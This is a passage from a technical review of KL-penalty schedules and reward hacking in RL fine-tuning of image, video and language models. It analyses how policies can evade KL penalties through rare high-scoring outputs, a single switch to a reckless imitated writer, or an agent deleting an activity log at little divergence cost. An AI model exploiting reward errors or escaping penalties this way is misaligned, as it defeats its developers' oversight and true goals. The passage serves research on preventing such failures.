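If the network could adjust each step independently, w_t would change only the speed of learning, while β_t would determine the result. Suppose an early step has a weight of 3 and a coefficient of 2, and both are 1 at late steps. The model learns three times as fast at the early step, but the penalty per nat is still twice as large there. If the weight of 3 applied only to the reward, the effective coefficient would be 2/3, and the early step would be less restrained than the late ones. Simply combining TempFlow-GRPO's weights with DiverseGRPO's penalty could therefore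 undo some of the penalty's protection. The separation isn't perfect when steps share network parameters, because a step where the model learns faster also has more influence on what the network does at the others.

Whether an early KL penalty is desirable depends on the reward. GenEval rewards the right number of objects in the right places, and a generator has to determine much of that early. TempFlow-GRPO improved GenEval by a large margin but PickScore, which rewards general appeal, by only about 1.7%. DiverseGRPO's results come from PickScore and HPSv3, which a model can increase substantially through style and finish. An early penalty might limit improvement much more on GenEval.

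Some prompts need both correction and variety in the same steps. For a picture of four wolves, the early steps influence both how many wolves appear and where they stand. A developer may want to correct the number and keep the positions varied, but a single coefficient for the whole step penalizes both kinds of change. The right setting then depends on how often the reference model draws the wrong number of wolves.

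## Whether placement reduces reward hacking, and what no placement prevents

A developer can usually reduce reward hacking by penalizing divergence more heavily at every step, though this slows learning. A schedule is therefore worth using only if it gives higher true quality than a uniform penalty that lets the model change just as much, or earn just as much proxy reward.

### What a fair test would need

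A fair test would keep the model, prompts, reward and sampler the same and change only how the KL coefficient varies between steps. The experimenter would then adjust each schedule's overall strength until the runs matched in either path KL or proxy reward.

At equal path KL, a perfectly trained uniform model gets the most proxy reward, so a non-uniform schedule should be judged on true quality. Its measured advantage can depend on whether the models are matched on path KL or on proxy reward. In the earlier two-step example with meaningless scores for details, spending all 0.45 nats on the choice of kind gave a true quality of 0.47, which is 0.08 higher than the 0.39 from a uniform coefficient at the same KL. A uniform model with the same proxy reward as that schedule, also 0.47, uses only 0.06 nats and has a true quality of 0.33, which is 0.14 lower than the schedule's.

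The quality measure must play no part in training, including choosing checkpoints or deciding which samples to penalize. Human ratings are the best measure. A second reward model provides weaker evidence, because two models trained on similar human comparisons may both overrate the same glossy style.

The runs also have to continue until true quality stops rising. Before that point, more optimization helps, so any schedule that loosens the penalty will look good. Running the same coefficients in reverse order would show whether their position matters, and reporting the KL divergence at each generation step would show whether the schedule changed where it occurs.

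None of the experiments so far does all this. GRPO-Guard changed the clipping, not the KL penalty, and the tests of DiverseGRPO and Archer had no matching uniform penalty as a baseline. Beyler and Bach compared schedules at similar rewards, but their reward was the true goal, so there was no faulty proxy to exploit.

*iADD* (2026) gives an example of a matched comparison, though for a different question. It compares the diversity of image generators at a fixed reward of 0.38, and their rewards at a fixed diversity of 1.285. A KL penalty like Fan and colleagues' made training more robust to reward hacking, but the paper's own method did better without one.

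### Image models with and without a penalty

With Flow-GRPO, Liu and colleagues found that a KL penalty could prevent most reward hacking. They tuned the coefficient to keep the divergence small and nearly constant during training. The penalized model took longer to train but could match the reward of an unpenalized one while preserving image quality. They concluded that the penalty is not equivalent to early stopping, whereas Gao and colleagues found that the two acted much alike in their language models.

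The damage from leaving out the penalty depended on the reward. With PickScore, image quality did not drop, but the images lost their variety. A test that measured only the quality of single images would not have detected that loss.

In *dFlowGRPO*, Wan, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on a discrete flow model, which represents a picture as 576 tokens and revises many of them at each step. They trained the model on GenEval twice, once with a KL coefficient of 0.01 and once with no penalty. Both versions reached a GenEval score of 0.93 after 3,300 steps. On pictures generated from a separate set of prompts, the penalized version scored higher on most of the other reward models.

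This is close to a comparison at equal proxy reward, and the penalty added only about 6% to the training time. But there was little hacking to prevent. Without a penalty, training on GenEval raised five of the six other scores and only slightly lowered the sixth, an aesthetic score. The computing budget also allowed only one training run per setting.

The form of the penalty makes the result harder to interpret. The formula raises the probability ratio for the whole image to the power 1/576 before estimating the divergence, so a total log-ratio of 5.76 gives a penalty of only 0.00005, which the coefficient then shrinks further. As printed, the formula also compares the model with the version that generated the batch, although the reference model appears in the objective. If the code does the same, the penalty limits how fast the model changes but not how far it moves from the reference model.

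### Penalties measured on the model's own samples

Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale* that the usual KL penalty fails because it compares the trained model with the reference on noisy images that the trained model produced. As training proceeds, these images become less like those the reference learned to denoise. The reference's predictions then become unreliable, so staying close to them does little to prevent reward hacking.

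The team at NVIDIA, Stanford and Tsinghua trained a video generator with a KL penalty coefficient of 0.1, ten times the value in their main comparison. The KL divergence levelled off midway through training, but noisy textures still appeared in later videos.

Their alternative, DDRL, adds noise to real videos or to images from the reference, and penalizes the trained model for denoising them badly. This is the ordinary training loss for diffusion models. It corresponds to forward KL, with the data distribution in place of the reference:

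$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[-e^{-(r(y)-Z)/\beta}\Big]-\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,\pi),\qquad Z=\beta\ln\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]$$

The exponential corrects for forward KL's different optimum, so the best model is exactly p_data multiplied by exp((r − Z)/β).

However, Ye and colleagues ran a version that drops the exponential and uses GRPO's normalized rewards. Its optimum should therefore be closer to Tang and Munos's solution for forward KL, which leaves more probability on low-reward outputs. This may explain some of DDRL's resistance to reward hacking.

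In the evaluation, 15 voters, half of them authors of the paper, made about 9,600 comparisons of videos without knowing which method had made each one. After 256 training iterations, voters preferred the original model's videos to those from Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO. The main comparison stopped at 128 iterations to limit this loss of quality. At that point, DDRL beat Flow-GRPO, DanceGRPO and the original model in all eight combinations of model size, reward and task, by 3 to 23 percentage points.

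Those votes are weaker evidence of hacking by the other methods. In seven of the eight settings, the original model lost to DDRL by more than DanceGRPO did, so DanceGRPO may still have been an improvement over the original model at that point. But the component scores show a warning sign on one task, where DanceGRPO raised the average reward from 0.41 to 0.72 while its score for following the prompt fell from 1.69 to 1.50. DDRL raised both, to 0.60 and 1.76.

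The image experiment comes closer to a fair test, because the team chose checkpoints with similar proxy scores. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 to render text. Their version of DanceGRPO was Flow-GRPO without its KL penalty and with the same starting noise for all images of a prompt. A method's vote margin is the percentage of comparisons it won against DDRL minus the percentage it lost.

| Method | Text accuracy (proxy) | Vote margin against DDRL | PickScore | ImageReward |
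|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.566 | – | 0.865 | 1.13 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.846 | −53.0 | 0.837 | 0.80 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.845 | −22.1 | 0.855 | 1.03 |
| DDRL | 0.823 | 0 | 0.865 | 1.14 |

At the same text accuracy, the version with a KL penalty did better on every measure than the version without one. But the KL version scored below the original model on both held-out scores, and voters clearly preferred DDRL. DDRL's advantage can't come from real photographs, because its data in this experiment came from the original model.

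DDRL changes the states where the penalty applies and the direction of the divergence. It also changes the placement, because it drops the theoretical weight on each step's squared error, as Diffusion-DPO does. We can't tell from the experiment which change mattered, so none of this counts against reweighting the penalty by step.

If the diagnosis is right, it even favours an early penalty. Both models start from the same random noise, so the reference should be most reliable at the first step and become less reliable as the trained model moves into unfamiliar states. Restraining the early steps would keep the later ones in states where the reference is still useful, while a heavier late penalty would rely on the reference where its predictions are worst. The run with a coefficient of 0.1 doesn't settle this, because the team tracked the total divergence and not at which steps it occurred.

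*Explore or Converge?* (2026) offers another explanation, that hacking comes from giving every denoising step the same final reward. Assigning credit to each step more accurately could make learning more efficient. But the final reward is already an unbiased, though noisy, signal, and the distribution it trains the model toward contains the reward model's mistakes. Assigning credit differently would not remove the incentive to exploit those mistakes unless it also changed that distribution.

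### Penalizing only suspicious images

He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, argue that a uniform penalty wastes effort on images whose rewards are accurate. Their method first looks for images that the proxy ranks much higher than other reward models do. An image's uncertainty is

$$U(x)=w_{\text{proxy}}(x)-\tfrac12\big(w_{\text{aesthetic}}(x)+w_{\text{ImageReward}}(x)\big)$$

where each w is the share of the batch that the image beats according to that reward model. An image that beats 95% of the batch on the proxy but only 40% and 50% on the others has an uncertainty of 0.5. The method initially penalizes the 10% of images with the highest uncertainty and adjusts this share during training.

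GARDO also replaces the reference with the current model whenever the divergence passes a threshold, and at least once every 100 steps. It multiplies the advantage of each above-average image by its distance from the most similar image in its group, so that unusual good images count for more.

The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 3.5, which scored 0.58 on text rendering and 0.63 on GenEval before training. The runs without GARDO skip GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and skipping it reduced hacking a little on its own.

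| Training reward | Penalty | Proxy | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original model | – | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| Text rendering | None | 0.92 | 22.05 | 8.32 | 19.4 |
| Text rendering | 0.01 on every image | 0.86 | 22.45 | 9.89 | 21.3 |
| Text rendering | GARDO without the diversity rule | 0.91 | 22.41 | 9.22 | 19.9 |
| Text rendering | GARDO | 0.92 | 22.41 | 9.75 | 21.6 |
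| GenEval | None | 0.94 | 22.06 | 6.91 | 15.9 |
| GenEval | 0.01 on every image | 0.81 | 22.50 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GenEval | GARDO without the diversity rule | 0.95 | 22.10 | 8.61 | 20.0 |
| GenEval | GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

At almost the same proxy score, GARDO had much better held-out scores than training without a penalty. The uniform penalty scored even higher on PickScore and HPSv3, but its proxy score was lower when training stopped. Because the runs were matched on training steps rather than proxy score, they can't show which penalty would be better at a GenEval score of 0.95.

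A second set of runs, using a different reinforcement learning method called DiffusionNFT, comes closer. A uniform penalty took 1,200 steps to reach 0.90 on GenEval, with an HPSv3 score of 10.04. GARDO reached 0.95 on GenEval and 12.17 on HPSv3 in 400 steps. GARDO also generalized better in a counting test. After training on pictures of one to nine objects, the model trained with GARDO drew ten objects correctly 38% of the time, compared with 28% for training without a penalty and 9% for training with a penalty coefficient of 0.04.

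Some of the measures were not fully independent of training. The paper counts the aesthetic score and ImageReward as unseen, but GARDO uses both to decide which images to penalize. The diversity score uses the same image features as the diversity rule. PickScore and HPSv3 are more independent of training, and on GenEval both scores ended slightly below the original model's. The evaluation included no human ratings.

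The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of choosing which images to penalize. A coefficient of 0.04 on a tenth of the images averages 0.004 per image, less than half the uniform run's 0.01. A lighter penalty would allow faster learning regardless of which images were penalized. Penalizing a random tenth would show how much the selection matters.

Replacing the reference during training weakens the KL penalty further. If training reaches the optimum for a coefficient β and the resulting model becomes the new reference, the next optimum multiplies the original distribution by exp(2r/β). After n such rounds, the effective coefficient is β/n. With a replacement at least every 100 steps, a 2,000-step run has about 20 rounds, which would reduce a coefficient of 0.04 to an effective 0.002. Rounds this short probably don't reach their optima, but the penalty no longer holds the model near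 the original reference.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested whether the same loosening works without replacing the reference. In language models, lowering β to β/n in round n did better than a fixed β but worse than replacing the reference, although the two methods have the same optimum in theory. The paper attributes this to the new reference holding the model near the good region it found in the previous round. A reference that follows the model too quickly loses this benefit. In *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026), letting the older copy of the model catch up quickly sped up training but made the divergence large and unstable, and the model ended up drawing plain text on flat backgrounds.

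GARDO's success isn't evidence against reweighting by step either, because a developer could use both. GARDO selects which images to penalize, and a schedule sets which steps. Both follow from the idea that the penalty should be heavier where the proxy is less reliable. GARDO's task is easier because other reward models can score a finished image directly, whereas finding the step at which the proxy went wrong requires judging a half-finished one.

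### When a weaker penalty improves the writing

In language models, the usual penalty can be too strong everywhere. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write stories. The model wrote two stories for each prompt, a smaller judge picked the better one, and online DPO updated the model. A separate 32-billion-parameter "Gold" judge, trained on Reddit votes, rated the results in Elo.

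Weakening the penalty by lowering β from 0.1 to 0.002, across five values, raised the ratings from both judges. The peak Gold rating was 357 at 0.1 and 1,122 at 0.002. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means stories from the 0.002 model would win about 99% of comparisons with stories from the 0.1 model. The one exception to the trend was that 0.02 scored slightly higher than 0.01.

So in this sweep, the weaker penalties led to improvement that also showed up in the Gold judge's ratings. The sweep doesn't show that weak penalties are safe, because it covered only about 260 training steps. Its KL figures were also smoothed, so they can't locate the divergence at which quality would start to fall. In another run with a β of 0.02, the Gold rating rose to 803 and then dropped to 501 by step 460. The judge in that run wrote out its reasoning before each verdict, whereas the judge in the sweep gave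 only a verdict, so over-optimization depended on the judge as well as on the penalty.

The Gold judge is also a model. It agreed with 79% of held-out Reddit votes on human stories, but its accuracy on stories written to score well with a judge is unknown. In one of the best runs, 94% of the stories had the same opening line. A judge that compares two stories at a time cannot penalize this repetition. A stronger penalty on the first few tokens might have kept the openings varied, but the Gold rating would not have reflected the benefit.

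A test of placement should first find the best uniform coefficient. If the baseline's β is 0.1 when 0.002 works better, almost any schedule that relaxes the penalty on some tokens will beat it.

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes another way a strong penalty can do harm. When an automatic checker accepts some wrong answers, the penalty keeps the model close to the reference's mix of right and wrong answers among those accepted. In one experiment, training was already suppressing the wrong answers, and raising β to 0.3 cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

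A uniform KL coefficient produces the tilted distribution, which keeps equally rewarded outputs in the same ratio as in the reference. Unequal coefficients change that ratio. In the original two-step example, suppose that rewarded outputs of kind A are correct and those of kind B exploit the checker. The reference produces five correct outputs for every exploit, and a uniform coefficient of any strength preserves that ratio. With a coefficient of 0.5 on the second step, lowering the first to 0.25 raises the ratio to about 13 to 1, while raising the first to 1 lowers the ratio to about 3 to 1.

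Placement can therefore reduce hacking in a way that no uniform coefficient can. But if kind A were the exploit, the same changes would have the opposite effects. An early penalty helps if the most promising beginnings lead to exploits, but hurts if they lead to correct answers.

### Rare outputs with enormous scores

Some failures need so little divergence that no reasonable schedule would stop them. For any set of coefficients, the total penalty can't exceed the largest coefficient times the path KL:

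$$\sum_t\beta_t\,\mathrm{KL}_t\;\le\;\beta_{\max}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

If a harmful policy has a path KL close to zero, its penalty is close to zero under every schedule with finite coefficients.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any average proxy reward with arbitrarily little KL divergence from the reference model, while its true quality stays about the same as the reference's. Errors are heavy-tailed when the probability of a large error falls more slowly than exponentially with its size.

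For example, suppose the proxy reward exceeds x with probability 1/x² under the reference model. The top billionth of outputs then score above 31,600. A model that produces one of these outputs 0.1% of the time, and otherwise copies the reference, has a KL divergence of only 0.013 nats from it. Its average reward rises by at least 31. If the probability of exceeding x were e^(−x) instead, the top billionth would score above only about 21, and the same shift would raise the average by about 0.02.

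Moving the penalty would not help. Even if training multiplied the coefficient by 100 at the step where the model turns towards these outputs, the model could still exploit the reward by producing them less often or shifting to even rarer ones. Freezing a step would work only if every such output required a change at that step. Capping either the reward or the log-ratio of whole outputs would work. If no output could become more than 100 times as likely as under the reference, the average of a non-negative reward could not exceed 100 times its original value.

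This failure may be uncommon in practice. Kwa and colleagues searched for extreme scores in several reward models and found tails that looked light. Rewards with a fixed maximum, such as GenEval's or a checked answer's, can't have heavy tails. But light tails don't guarantee good results, because their theorem for light tails also assumes that the errors are independent of true quality. A reward model that scores answers higher for being long can violate that assumption.

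### One departure, then the reference's own behaviour

A reference model imitates many kinds of writer, and some of them behave badly. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) show why this weakens a KL penalty. They treat the reference as a Bayesian predictor that assigns probabilities to several hypotheses about the person it imitates and updates them as it processes more text.

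Suppose such a predictor gives a weight of 0.001 to the hypothesis that the writer is reckless. It must then give any text at least a thousandth of the probability that the reckless writer would. A model trained to copy the reckless writer exactly therefore has a KL divergence from the predictor of at most ln 1000, or about 6.9 nats, whether the text has 50 tokens or 50,000. After the first reckless passage, the predictor puts most of its weight on the reckless hypothesis and predicts more of the same, so further reckless text adds almost nothing to the divergence.

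At a β of 0.1, the penalty for the whole text is at most 0.69 units of reward. A longer task offers more reward, but the penalty doesn't grow with it.

Cohen and colleagues expect the problem to be worst in unfamiliar situations. The predictor has little evidence there about what a trustworthy person would do, so more hypotheses remain plausible, and following a bad one incurs a smaller KL penalty. A capable system would then have a reason to create an unprecedented situation before following a bad hypothesis.

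Moving the penalty helps only if the developer knows where the departure must happen. Multiplying the coefficient by ten on the first five tokens would raise the penalty for an immediate switch to as much as 6.9 units, but the model could switch at the sixth token with a penalty of 0.69. Qi and colleagues' constraint on the opening tokens works for refusals because a refusal normally happens at the start. Rules like Archer's, which relax the penalty where the model is uncertain, could make this failure easier, since the model is likely to be uncertain in unfamiliar situations.

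The argument is mainly about more capable systems. Cohen and colleagues write that current models are too weak to show the failure exactly as the theory describes, but they found signs that the theory is relevant when they fine-tuned a language model. They propose using a more cautious predictor as the reference, without changing the schedule. It would allow only behaviour that the trusted person might choose under all of its plausible hypotheses, and would ask for help when those hypotheses conflict.

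### Small changes in actions with large consequences

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2025) studies systems that act in an outside world. It defines reward hacking as occurring when a proxy is correlated with true reward under the reference policy, but optimizing the proxy produces a policy with less true reward than the reference. A penalty on action probabilities can fail to prevent this because a small change in actions can lead to very different situations.

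Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions on a server, and at one point the reference model would delete the activity log 0.1% of the time. Raising this probability to 10% adds 0.37 nats of KL, or 0.0004 nats per action averaged over the task. But it makes the agent 100 times as likely to do the rest of its work without a log.

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare how often two policies reach each combination of situation and action. They measure the difference with chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared probability ratio under the reference and subtracts one. If r is the correlation between the proxy and true reward, and each gain is in standard deviations under the reference, then

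$$\text{true gain}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\Big(\text{proxy gain}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

The square root is the most that the uncorrelated part of the proxy could have contributed to the proxy gain. With a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, the true gain is at least 0.5 if the chi-squared divergence is 1. At a divergence of 4, the lower bound falls to −0.25, so the policy could be worse than the reference.

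Moving the penalty could help more with this failure than with the other two. A developer who knows that deleting a log is dangerous can put a very large coefficient on that action and leave the coefficients on other actions unchanged. But the developer has to know every such action in advance. Penalizing the change in how often the policy reaches each situation doesn't require a list of dangerous actions, but it does require estimating those frequencies for each policy.

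For text without tools, the situation before each token is the prompt and the words so far. The path KL already covers any change in these, so measuring divergence over situations instead of actions adds nothing. Replacing KL with chi-squared still makes a difference, because KL adds only a small penalty when rare outputs become much more common. If a kind of response goes from one in a million to one in a hundred, the KL divergence is only 0.08 nats, while the chi-squared divergence is about 100.

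Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, derive a related bound for language models. The gap between average proxy reward and average true reward is at most

$$\sqrt{1+\chi^2}\;\times\;\text{the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training distribution}$$

Here the chi-squared divergence compares the prompts and responses after training with those used to train the reward model. If the prompts are the same and the reference model generated the responses used to train the reward model, the one-in-a-million example gives a multiplier of about 10. A reward model with a typical error of 0.05 could then have an average error as large as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

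The bound of Tang and colleagues has no separate terms for individual tokens, so a schedule can improve it only by changing which complete responses the model writes. If the choices at different tokens were independent, 1 + χ² for the response would be the product of its values at each token. Doubling 1 + χ² at one token would then double it for the whole response, regardless of the token's position.
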